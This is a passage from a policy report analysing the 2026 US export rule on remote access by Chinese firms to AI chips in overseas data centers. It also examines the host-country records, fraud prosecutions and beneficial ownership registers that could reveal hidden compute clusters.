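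If a data center installs chips for European customers and rents them to a Chinese customer a year later, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, needs a license, even if they had no part in the original purchase. This matters because suppliers can't predict every future tenant when they check a buyer. One example is the Beijing firm that took over a lease on 200 servers in Malaysia. If those servers had eight H100s each, they would be over the limit, and the change of tenant would now require a license.

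**Existing customers.** Data centers that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that wants next year's chips, but less so for one that already has all the chips it needs and a tenant on a long contract. Some shipments already on their way also get a 30-day grace period.

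**Recommender systems.** The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users. BIS considers them less dangerous than advanced AI models. The exemption could be important for ByteDance, whose app TikTok depends on recommendations, and for Alibaba's online shops. But a customer can later use the same accelerators to train a language model, and many cloud operators can't see what their customers run, as the company that wrote to BIS in 2008 pointed out. An operator that relies on this exemption may have little evidence that it applies beyond the customer's own statement.

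Exporters also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption makes it easier for an American cloud company to import chips into Malaysia than for a Malaysian one, but the American company still needs a license if it rents enough of them to Chinese customers.

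The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Japan is not on it, so a Japanese operator with only Japanese customers is not affected. Datasection would need a license to keep serving Tencent unless an exemption applies.

**Penalties for host countries.** The Commerce Department plans to look for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It could restrict imports from them, require licenses for more chip exports or lower their status in the US export control system. It could also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The risk of these penalties gives a host country a reason to find out who uses its data centers, even if its own laws don't require it. BIS's summary doesn't specify how much evasion a government could miss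 before it counted as tolerating it.

### How much compute is 12 million TPP?

The threshold covers far less compute than the largest AI companies use. An H100 makes the conversion fairly simple:

1. **TPP of one chip.** An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Multiplied by 16, that gives a TPP of about 15,800.
2. **Number of chips.** 12,000,000 divided by 15,800 is about 760 H100s.
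3. **Operations in 90 days.** At 40% utilization, the total is 760 × 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second × 0.4 × 7.78 million seconds, or about 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

The same threshold equals only about 300 B200s, which would fill a little over four of the racks that Indosat bought. At the prices that Indosat and ByteDance's supplier paid or planned to pay, these chips would cost roughly $13 million to $21 million.

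Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. That is more than 200 times what a cluster at the threshold could do in 90 days, and the cluster would need over 50 years to do that many operations. The largest training runs of 2026 are probably bigger, but developers rarely publish the figures.

Smaller runs can still produce useful models. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so 760 H100s could supply the same compute in about five months. A Chinese company could therefore train a model like V3 abroad without needing a license, though V3 is far behind the best models of late 2026.

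The threshold is based on the size of the cluster and doesn't limit how long a tenant can use it. A tenant that used 760 H100s for a full year would get about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, close to the EU's threshold of 10^25. A tenant could also rent from several unconnected operators, each of which would see only its own share. Splitting one training run this way would be slow and difficult, but the tenant could train several smaller models or serve users from different sites. An investigator would have to combine the operators' records to see the total.

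The table compares the threshold with some of the clusters and tenders described earlier. It counts each B200 as 2.5 H100s and ignores any exemptions.

| Cluster or tender | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance through Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s planned | 1.4 billion | About 118 times |
| Tencent through Datasection, Japan | 15,000 B200s | 590 million | About 49 times |
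| INF Tech through Indosat, Indonesia | 2,304 Blackwell chips | 91 million | About 7.6 times |
| Suzhou institute's request, location unknown | 4,000 A100s | 20 million | About 1.7 times |
| Southern University's rental, location unknown | 8 A100s | 40,000 | About 0.3% |

The large leases are so far above the threshold that BIS could raise it severalfold in response to comments and still cover the clusters that matter most for training advanced models. Most university rentals are far below the threshold.

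### Does BIS have the authority?

When Senator McCormick introduced the Remote Access Security Act, he said BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote use under current law. A company challenging the November rule could quote this and add that the House would hardly have voted to give BIS a power it already had.

BIS wrote the rule to avoid this problem by requiring a license for supplying or transferring chips. BIS has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use them, and it considers the new requirement a "logical extension of existing controls". Renting out a computer is still not an export in itself, and Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on the cloud without entirely reversing it.

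This defense is strongest for new shipments. It is weaker when a data center changes tenants, because nothing is shipped. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, but a court might ask how this differs from regulating the rental. A challenge would still be difficult, because the 2018 Act exempts most export control decisions from the usual court review of agency rules.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The officials who have to interpret the rule may not have chosen its wording, though this does not make it invalid.

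If a court struck down part of the rule, Congress could pass the Remote Access Security Act to replace it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, supports both the rule and the act. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he calls the rule an important step against loopholes that China had exploited for years.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

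A dispute could arise over the earlier deployments, where Morrison Foerster finds BIS's legal claims contestable. BIS writes in the rule's introduction that companies already needed a license to export advanced chips "for" firms with a Chinese parent. If "for" covers chips that a host buys to rent to a Chinese firm, Indosat's purchase for INF might have needed a license in 2024.

The companies have a strong argument that they were not breaking the law before the new rule. BIS had told cloud providers since 2009 that their service was outside the regulations, and its 2025 warning about training was limited to dangerous uses. In Wiley Rein's reading, US controls did not previously prevent data centers from offering remote access to China. The new rule also gives existing providers 90 days to get a license, which makes more sense if most of them had not already been breaking the law.

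An operator that fears punishment for an old contract has a reason to hide its records. BIS would probably get more information if it made clear that operators could report past rentals without being punished, unless they had lied about their customers or moved chips illegally.

### Can BIS enforce the rule?

BIS is a small agency, with a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2024. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would cost about 13 times that. BIS's Megaspeed case took more than two years to lead to an Entity List designation. The agency must now consider applications from data centers around the world and investigate tenants that may be using shell companies.

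Companies, rather than BIS, will do much of the enforcement. Nvidia and the large server makers have a lot to lose if they break US law, so they may refuse doubtful orders before BIS has investigated anyone. Banks can likewise refuse loans to doubtful operators. This screening works less well for data centers that already have their chips, because nobody needs to approve another sale. BIS may learn about those data centers only from an informant, an inspection or the operator's own application.

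### Would the rule hurt US companies more than Chinese ones?

The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, expects the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill to limit AI innovation in the United States as well as in rival countries. The same objection applies to the November rule. Chinese tenants pay for data centers full of American hardware, and American cloud companies would also lose some business. The delayed and canceled contracts that SemiAnalysis has tracked give some idea of the cost, though some of those losses may be temporary.

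American chip makers' losses depend on whether other customers want the chips. If Nvidia can sell everything it makes, fewer orders from Malaysia mean more chips for buyers elsewhere. The loss would then fall mostly on operators that borrowed money for a Chinese tenant. American cloud companies might gain from the rule, because they can import chips into the five named countries without the license their local competitors need.

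Another concern is that Chinese companies will buy more Chinese chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued for years that export controls encourage China to develop its own chips. A company that loses its cluster in Malaysia may well order from Huawei, and its money could help Huawei improve its products. In the short term, though, Chinese chip makers can't meet demand, and companies had already been renting abroad despite pressure from Beijing to buy at home. The rule also makes it harder for some chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad, which could slow the development of Chinese alternatives.

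### Is rented compute easier to control than sold chips?

Some people would rather let Chinese companies rent American chips than buy them, because a data center can disconnect a tenant in minutes, but a chip in China is hard to recover. The data center's operator also has payment records and some information about how the tenant uses the machines. If Chinese companies can't rent, more of them may turn to smugglers, and the US would lose even that limited information.

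This is a good argument for supervised rentals, but it depends on the operator disconnecting the customer in time. Once a company has trained a model abroad, it can copy the finished model to China and keep it. The operator also has to know who the customer is. A tenant can rent under another name, and an operator that depends on one customer for most of its income has a strong reason not to check that customer's identity too closely.

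The argument also makes current US policy look inconsistent. BIS considers requests to sell H200s to China case by case, the same standard it now applies to large rentals abroad. A sale gives up physical control of the chip, while a rental license could include conditions and an end date. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that H200 sales increase the number of advanced chips in China and make enforcement harder. BIS could reasonably be more willing to approve a rental than a sale if the renter is a named company and BIS can inspect the data center.

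### The first effects

The clearest effect so far has been Nvidia's halt on AI server shipments to four of the five named countries, all but Brazil. The halt applied to whole countries, so it also affected buyers with no Chinese customers. It may be temporary, and it does not show how many licenses BIS will grant.

The effect on existing rentals is harder to see. The warnings from Tencent and Alibaba and the pause in bank lending suggest companies expect BIS to enforce the rule. But no public reports have yet emerged of a data center disconnecting a large Chinese tenant or receiving a license to keep one.

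The 17 February deadline should produce better evidence. An operator that applies for a license must tell BIS about a tenant it may never have named. Others might end their contracts, and some might keep quiet, hoping BIS does not know about them. If a known Chinese customer leaves and a newly registered company soon rents the same machines, BIS would have good reason to check who is behind it.

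## Which host-country rules and records would bring a hidden cluster to light?

Authorities in a host country can usually find out that a large cluster exists and who imported its chips. They have more trouble finding out whose models run on it, because that information is mostly in private contracts. In Malaysia and Singapore, renting compute to a Chinese company is not an offense in itself, so officials there have had to look for other offenses, such as a false statement to customs or a supplier.

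Host authorities are still hard to replace because they can search a building and seize records, while foreign inspectors need consent. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs described BIS's June 2025 inspection of Megaspeed as "voluntary" in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

### Malaysia's permit for chips that leave

Since July 2025, exporting high-performance US AI chips from Malaysia, or shipping them through it, has required a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. Importing the same chips requires no permit, according to a trade ministry statement in AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). The permit therefore controls diversion, and a company that imports 10,000 accelerators and rents them to a hidden tenant for five years never has to apply for one.

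Malaysia's export permit requirement came too late to help much with Megaspeed. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had received more than 200 shipments by June 2025. If some of those chips left Malaysia before July, the exporter's only offence under Malaysian law may have been lying to customs. For later exports, an investigator who can show that chips left without a permit would not have to prove where they went.

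On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) quotes him as saying "I cannot see what law that we need to use" if the company bought chips for its own use in data centers. The next day his ministry said it was checking with customs whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips. The statements are compatible because the permit rule covers chips that leave the country, but not foreign use of chips that stay.

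The ministry also denied that it had ever cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and described its visits to their data centers as routine monitoring. Almost 11 months earlier, Megaspeed had said that the ministry was among those that had reviewed it and found no evidence of violations. A company can easily present an official visit as clearance if the officials don't publish what they checked.

Malaysia is considering a law to monitor data centers. AsiaOne reports that the government wants applicants to disclose a facility's operator, its location and its number of graphics processors, the most common type of accelerator. Officials could then compare the declared chips with imports. But the reported list doesn't include tenants, so a truthful application for one of Megaspeed's sites could give Speedmatrix's name, an address in Johor and a chip count without mentioning Alibaba. The disclosures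 would also come from companies that plan to build, so to find existing clusters, the law would have to cover data centers already running, of which Malaysia had 55 in November 2026.

Investment officials may already know who some tenants are. The US Entity List gave PT Megaspeed International's location as Malaysia, but Malaysia's trade ministry replied that the company was neither an operator nor a tenant there. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that the ministry relied on the records of the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), and that the company is Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. MIDA evidently has some information on tenants, but the reply does not show how complete it is or whether landlords must report new leases.

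A national task force under the trade and digital ministries also coordinates data center policy. It has dealt mainly with power, water and investment. It could ask about tenants when a project needs approval, but it would have little reason to ask again when a lease changes.

Malaysia's other steps, such as its advice to data centers to drop blacklisted companies, relied on cooperation. The trade ministry asked Washington how the November 2026 rule treats services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). It also urged Nvidia to be open about its dealings with Megaspeed, as Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026) reports. If Nvidia shared its sales records, Malaysian officials could match them against customs entries and the machines on site.

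### Singapore's server-fraud case

Singapore has prosecuted server sales under its fraud law. The case began with an anonymous tip that servers, possibly containing Nvidia chips, were going to Malaysia and perhaps then elsewhere. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the tip did not come from any government. On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men the next day.

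The main accusation is that the defendants lied to suppliers. In the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), police allege that three officers of the Aperia group of companies told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that the company Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

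Prosecutors have to prove that a buyer lied to a supplier, but not that anyone broke US export rules or that a chip reached China. This approach works only if suppliers ask who will use their servers, since a buyer who is never asked has no need to lie. An end-user statement is therefore worth having even when the supplier can't check it.

The police also brought money-laundering charges, for which they traced payments into the defendants' bank accounts. They have barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million that they say one defendant bought partly with criminal proceeds. Li is also charged with helping the director of a different company neglect his duties. A conviction on that charge could make people more careful about lending their names to shell companies.

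Prosecutors told a court in March 2025 that the case involved $390 million in transactions, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). On 13 November 2026 they charged Shi Bingzhe, who held senior posts at two companies that had purportedly bought 917 servers from Aperia. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) puts the total charged at five people and six companies. If the $390 million paid for those 917 servers, they cost about $425,000 each, which is a normal price for a server with eight AI chips. However, the two figures may cover different machines. No verdict was public by mid-November, more than 20 months after the raids.

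The police have made less progress on Megaspeed, which was part of the same wave of investigations. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, the servers passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia without entering the local market. To test what the companies had declared, the police needed records from the countries the servers came from and went to. They sought information about Super Micro, which gave only limited cooperation. Repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 have also produced little.

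In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to charge Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, over the declarations. They found that she had knowingly played down her role in the company, gave her a warning and barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

This is one government's account of a disagreement with another. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the two sides have since agreed to keep discussing the case. If the ministry's dates are right, the two countries investigated Megaspeed separately for months. The ministry says Singapore first learned of US interest in the company on 24 June 2025, four months after its own police started investigating and nine months after a BIS official saw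 boxes of hardware in Johor. That is hard to reconcile with reports that US officials shared their concerns with Singapore after the Johor visit, unless they did so much later or told a different agency.

Singapore also has records about many chips that never arrive there. It accounted for about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, according to Asia Times. But a minister said in February 2025 that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue (AsiaOne). Singaporean customs officers would therefore see few of these chips, but contracts, invoices and bank records there could reveal much more, including about clusters in Malaysia and Indonesia.

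### Thailand, Indonesia, Japan and the United Arab Emirates

Malaysia's response to the November 2026 rule is much better documented than those of the other main host countries, which have said less publicly about what they check.

Fulcrum considers Thailand more exposed than Malaysia. Thailand's data centers have multiplied, and the Bangkok firm that US officials suspect of diverting servers has ties to the national AI effort, so a serious investigation would have to examine one of the government's own partners. Thailand's main law on sensitive exports, from 2019, targets weapons of mass destruction, so it might not cover accelerators bound for an ordinary Chinese data center.

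Indonesia has long lacked a general law on exports of sensitive technology, but a 2020 regulation requires cloud companies and other online services to register with the communications ministry. It also gives officials broad power, on paper, to demand access to systems and data for supervision or law enforcement. The register might lead an investigator to an operator like Indosat, and the investigator could then ask Indosat about INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up that uses its chips.

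Japan controls exports of advanced technology, but Tencent uses chips in a cluster near Osaka, and none of them has to leave Japan. Stock market disclosures may be a better source. Datasection, which operates the cluster, is a listed company and has to tell investors about contracts that could affect its share price, though it can leave out the customer's name.

US export licenses impose reporting duties for some clusters in the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to G42, an Abu Dhabi company with close ties to the ruling family, subject to security and reporting requirements. Both governments should therefore know a good deal about who uses those chips. But the reports are not public, so a third country would have to rely on what Washington or Abu Dhabi told it about their contents.

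### What the existing records contain

Government offices collect information on data centers for taxes, planning and trade statistics, but they usually don't ask who trains AI models there. The table shows what each type of record normally contains. Its contents are partly inferred, and practice differs between countries.

| Record | Landlord | Chip owner | Tenant | End user | Readers outside government |
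|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs entries | No | Often, as the importer | Only if it brings its own machines | No | Buyers of trade data, in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia |
| Building and power approvals | Yes | Seldom | Seldom | No | Often anyone for planning papers; few for power contracts |
| Telecom and cloud licenses | Sometimes | If it also runs the service | No | No | Often anyone, for the list of license holders |
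| Investment incentives | If it applied | If it applied | Sometimes | Seldom | Mostly totals and selected projects |
| Tax filings and invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the paying customer | Only if it pays directly | Almost nobody |
| Loan security | If it borrowed | If it borrowed | Sometimes, through the lease | Seldom | Lenders for the contracts; anyone for some registers of secured loans |

Customs entries are most useful when the company that imports the chips also runs them. Speedmatrix brought its own servers into Malaysia, so an investigator could identify the operator from the import record. But the customs record for a cluster that Indosat bought would not show that INF was a tenant.

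**Building and power approvals** help investigators find large sites but are a poor guide to what is inside them. Mustaffa reports that Johari put the maximum power demand of Malaysia's 117 data centers at about 23,500 megawatts. That is almost eight times the capacity SemiAnalysis found under construction in early 2025, and fewer than half of the approved projects are operating. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may reserve far more electricity than they currently need, half of it for Chinese clients, to lock in the price. An investigator who mistook these reservations for actual use would count clusters that don't exist.

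Leases are more precise. Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts from the Singapore-based landlord DayOne, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). That is enough for roughly 18,000 H100s or 9,000 B200s, so this lease could cover at most about 13% of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed imported. Tan notes a New York Times report that Speedmatrix also ran chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL. If every landlord had to report its tenants and how much power each rents, officials could add up Megaspeed's capacity and see how many imported chips it could hold.

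**Telecom and cloud licenses** identify companies that offer a service to others. An inspector could use them to list operators to question, but a company that runs a cluster only for its own corporate group might not need a license.

Officials can question companies that apply for **investment incentives**, and a company that wants a tax break has a reason to answer. MIDA's records on tenants may come from this process. However, the answers can go out of date, and a company with a rich hidden customer could forgo the tax break.

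**Tax records** may be the best official source on tenants. Malaysia has been phasing in electronic invoices since 2024, starting with the largest companies. The invoices go through the tax authority and identify the buyer, so a search for large payments to data center operators could quickly produce a list of tenants. The list would be less useful if the tenant paid an affiliate abroad. If Alibaba's shell company paid Megaspeed in Singapore, the Malaysian authorities might see only payments between Megaspeed and its own subsidiary. Tax secrecy could also stop officials from using the records to look for hidden clusters.

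**Loan security** is the property or income that a borrower pledges to a lender. It can include a tenant's rent, so lenders may hear when a lease ends. On 24 November 2026, shortly after the US listed Speedmatrix, DayOne began telling its lenders that it was ending the contract (Malaysiakini). DayOne also hopes to sell shares in the United States, where it would probably have to describe its main customers and legal risks to investors.

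DayOne grew out of the Chinese data center company GDS, which still owns a quarter of it, according to Asia Times. That evidently didn't stop DayOne from moving within days to drop a blacklisted tenant. Pressure from lenders and the planned share sale may have mattered more, but a state-owned landlord that needs neither loans nor a share sale might have kept quiet.

These records are useful even if no single office has all of them. Customs can report the number of chips, landlords the space and power, and the tax authority the payments. But someone has to combine them, and Malaysia seems to have started its customs check on Speedmatrix's re-exports only after the Megaspeed scandal broke.

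### Why host governments might not want to look

Data centers bring Malaysia a lot of money, and losing either American or Chinese investment would be expensive. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in the country's data centers at nearly $100 billion since 2021. Data centers and cloud services made up 35.2% of all the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with around RM38 billion each (Mustaffa). Some of the Singaporean money may come from Chinese companies with subsidiaries in Singapore.

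Malaysia and Singapore both say they do not enforce another country's unilateral export controls, though they expect companies to take such controls into account. The reasons are partly sovereignty and partly practical. US rules on AI chips have changed course repeatedly since January 2025, and a host country that copied them into its own law would have had to keep amending it.

Fulcrum warns that host governments risk US sanctions if they are too lenient with Chinese investors, and could lose Chinese money if they are too eager to please Washington. It argues that many governments in the region lack the capacity, rather than the will, to trace owners and monitor data centers. Limited capacity is probably part of the problem, but more inspectors would not have given Malaysia's minister the law he said he lacked, or Singapore's capable police the foreign records they were missing.

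The November rule's penalties probably give host countries their strongest reason to look closely for hidden clusters. But the penalties could also discourage officials from searching, because finding a large cluster would prove that the government had missed it earlier. Washington could reduce this problem by promising not to penalize countries for clusters they discover and report themselves.

Private financing may change a host's incentives faster than diplomacy does. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble getting funding. Lenders now have a reason to ask about tenants even where the government doesn't, though tenants also have a stronger reason to lie.

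### What makes a host country revealing

A country can be revealing to its own officials, to outsiders, to both or to neither. Singapore's police can seize documents and follow bank payments, but the public learns little until they charge someone. Malaysia has weaker rules on data centers, yet reporters could reconstruct billions of dollars of Megaspeed's purchases from Malaysian import records. Several features matter:

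- **Tenant reporting.** Landlords and operators should have to say who rents their space or machines and report any change.
- **Inspection without suspicion.** Officials who need evidence of a crime before they can read a contract will miss tenants who have broken no local law.
- **Penalties for false end-user statements.** Singapore's fraud law makes a lie to a supplier risky even though the country doesn't enforce US export controls.
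- **Public access.** Trade data, planning papers and stock market disclosures let outsiders find what officials overlook or prefer not to mention.
- **Independent companies.** If the landlord, the operator and the bank have different owners, more people know about the tenant and some of them may have reasons to talk. A state that owns all three can keep the secret more easily.
- **Protection for informants.** An anonymous tip started Singapore's largest server case, so a safe way to report could be worth as much as another register.
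- **Quick exchange of records with other countries.** Without it, a company can buy in Singapore, install in Malaysia and take payment somewhere else, and each government will see only a part of the business.

A tenant that wants to stay hidden can also consider these features when choosing a country. Stricter reporting rules in Malaysia might push some clusters to neighboring countries that require less reporting, and Megaspeed already had companies in Indonesia and Thailand.

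## Would ownership disclosures reveal who is behind a cluster?

Ownership records could link Apex, the Singaporean shell company in the Megaspeed case, to its parent Alibaba. But an investigator would already have to know Apex's name and have access to records in both Singapore and the Cayman Islands. Ownership records probably would not identify Tencent as the user of the chips near Osaka, or INF Tech as the user of those in Jakarta, because neither is known to own any part of the company that runs the cluster it uses.

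### How an ownership register works

Ordinary company registers list directors and often shareholders, but a shareholder can be another company, perhaps in a country with closed records. Beneficial ownership registers are meant to identify the people behind these companies. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) gives the usual definition of a beneficial owner: someone who holds at least 25% of a company's shares, voting rights or other ownership interests, or who controls or benefits from it in another way.

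The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and publishes a list of countries with weak controls. Since 2022 it has expected each country to have a public body hold information on who ultimately owns or controls companies, or an equally efficient alternative. Each country can set the ownership stake that makes someone reportable, up to 25%. If nobody holds a stake that large, the company must look for someone who controls it by other means. If it finds no one, it names a senior manager.

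This last step can make a register unhelpful for investigating large technology companies. If no individual owns a quarter of the group, the entry for a subsidiary may give only a manager's name. Governments designed these registers to find people who launder money, but someone investigating a cluster usually wants the name of a company.

A company normally has to identify and report its own owners. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the UK Government (2026) explains that a trustee who holds more than 25% of a company's shares for someone else's benefit can count as a person with significant control. If a beneficiary has significant influence or control over the trust, the company must report the beneficiary too. The company may have to rely on the trustee to identify that beneficiary.

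Most registrars have traditionally recorded whatever companies told them. In November 2025 the UK began requiring directors and beneficial owners to verify their identities. This makes it harder to register an invented person, but a real person with a valid passport can still pose as the owner of someone else's company.

### Who has to report, and who can look

The table gives the main rules in the places where these companies are most often registered. Most of the laws also cover people who control a company without reaching the ownership threshold.

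| Place | Who reports, and to whom | Ownership threshold | Who may look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | The company, to the company registrar | More than 25% | Public agencies |
| Malaysia | The company, to the Companies Commission | 20% | Mainly authorities |
| Hong Kong | The company keeps its own register | More than 25% | Law enforcement officers |
| British Virgin Islands | The company, through its registered agent, to the registrar | 10% | Authorities, with plans for limited access by others |
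| Cayman Islands | The company, through its service provider, to the authorities | 25% | Authorities, and people with a legitimate interest |
| European Union | The company, to a national register | 25% | Authorities, firms that must check their customers, and people with a legitimate interest |
| United States | Only foreign companies registered to do business there, to the Treasury | 25% | Authorities, and banks with the customer's consent |

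In Hong Kong, it is hard to investigate a company discreetly because officials have to ask the company itself for its register. Singapore has had a central register since 2020, and in June 2025 it began requiring companies to report which directors and shareholders are nominees, meaning they act on someone else's behalf. The public can see that a person is a nominee but not who they act for.

Alibaba's ownership chain shows how a search might go. Singapore's ordinary company records should list a Cayman entity as Apex's shareholder. Under Cayman law, a subsidiary of a company listed on an approved stock exchange can report the listing instead of naming individuals. Here the listing would be more useful than a person's name because it would lead directly to Alibaba. Singaporean officials could ask the Cayman authorities for the entry, but a reporter would have to show a legitimate interest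 to get it.

The EU has repeatedly changed who may see its member countries' company ownership registers. According to Transparency International EU, a 2015 directive opened them to authorities, financial intelligence units, and firms that must check their customers, such as banks and law offices. A 2018 directive extended access to everyone. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access as too great an intrusion on privacy. A 2024 directive now gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists and researchers.

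Many governments have been slow to put this into practice. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) reports that the European Commission sent letters of formal notice to 18 of the 27 member states on 25 September 2026, because they had missed deadlines or had not told the Commission about their changes. The 18 include Germany, France, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. When the two-month reply period ended on 25 November, some countries had passed a law but had not yet opened a way to apply, and others had only bills or drafts.

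Even when these routes are open, they may not help someone looking for hidden compute. The EU defines legitimate interest in terms of money laundering, related crimes and terrorist financing. Renting accelerators under another name may be none of these, so a registrar could reasonably refuse access. RUSI's *The Role of Beneficial Ownership Transparency in the Hard Power Era*, an October 2026 commentary by Matthew McGlynn, argues that Britain and its allies should treat ownership transparency as a national security capability as well as an anti-corruption ideal. Access rules written for national security could cover foreign-hosted clusters.

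The United States has retreated furthest from ownership disclosure. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, about 32 million companies were due to report their owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. The California server maker Aivres would therefore not have to report its owners, although outsiders have struggled to establish how much of it Inspur still holds. Meanwhile, BIS expects data center operators in Malaysia to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

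### Three tests of whose company it is

Lawmakers have three main tests for whether a company counts as Chinese or as part of a blacklisted group: the size of its owners' stakes, where its ultimate parent is headquartered, and who controls it, through ownership or otherwise. These tests can give different results for the same company even when everyone agrees on the facts.

Suppose a Chinese parent holds 60% of a Cayman company, which holds 50% of a Singaporean company. An unrelated Singaporean investor owns the other half. There are two ways to calculate the parent's stake:

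- **Multiply the links.** 60% × 50% = 30%. If every company paid out all its profits, the parent would receive 30% of what the Singaporean company earned.
- **Follow each link of at least 50%.** The parent owns more than half of the Cayman company, so the Cayman company's whole stake counts as the parent's. The answer is 50%.

Multiplying the ownership stakes is a good way to measure who gets the money, but following the chain of control is better for measuring votes. The parent can outvote the other Cayman shareholders, so it can decide how the Cayman company votes its entire 50% stake.

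A register of individual owners requires tracing ownership one link further. If one person owns 80% of the Chinese parent, multiplying the stakes gives them 24% of the Singaporean company, which is over Malaysia's 20% threshold but just under the common 25% one. They might still have to appear in a register with a 25% threshold because they control the companies in between.

**The headquarters test** does not require adding up percentages. It also works better than checking where a company is incorporated, since the top companies of both Alibaba and Tencent are Cayman companies run from China. But it is unclear who the parent is when two unrelated investors each own half, as in the example. If the Cayman company held 51%, the Chinese parent would very probably count as the ultimate parent. A company can also move its headquarters. The fashion retailer Shein started in China and is now headquartered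 in Singapore, and another company could make the same move on paper while its managers stayed where they were.

**A control test** covers voting agreements, the power to appoint directors, and informal influence. It would suit a case like Megaspeed's, where Alice Huang kept running the company after her name disappeared from its filings. But investigators may need months to prove who gives the orders, whereas an exporter can read a share register in minutes.

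The table applies the tests to the company that runs a cluster.

| Arrangement | At least 50% ownership | Headquarters of ultimate parent | Control by any means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60% and 50% chain above | Met if the rule follows each link | Unclear | Met if the parent directs the company |
| Chinese firm directly owns 49%, a local investor 51% | Not met | Probably not met | Met if the minority owner has the real power |
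| Local nominee holds all the shares for a Chinese firm | Met in substance, but not on paper | Met in substance, but not on paper | Met if someone can prove the arrangement |
| Chinese tenant owns no shares | Not met | Not met | Possibly met, depending on the contract |

The November 2026 rule avoids the problem in the last row by applying the headquarters test to the customer. It can therefore cover ByteDance's use of Aolani's cluster regardless of who owns Aolani, but the data center still has to know that its customer is ByteDance.

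### The 50% affiliates rule

BIS adopted the link-by-link method for its Entity List in late September 2025. Until then, it had treated a listed company's subsidiary as unrestricted if the subsidiary was legally distinct and not itself listed. A listed company could therefore set up a new company abroad that would remain unrestricted until BIS discovered it and added it to the list.

BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extended the restrictions automatically to any foreign company at least half owned by one or more listed firms. If the Chinese parent in the example were on the Entity List, the rule would restrict the Cayman company because the parent owns 60% of it. The rule would then also restrict the Singaporean company, because the Cayman company, now restricted itself, owns 50% of it.

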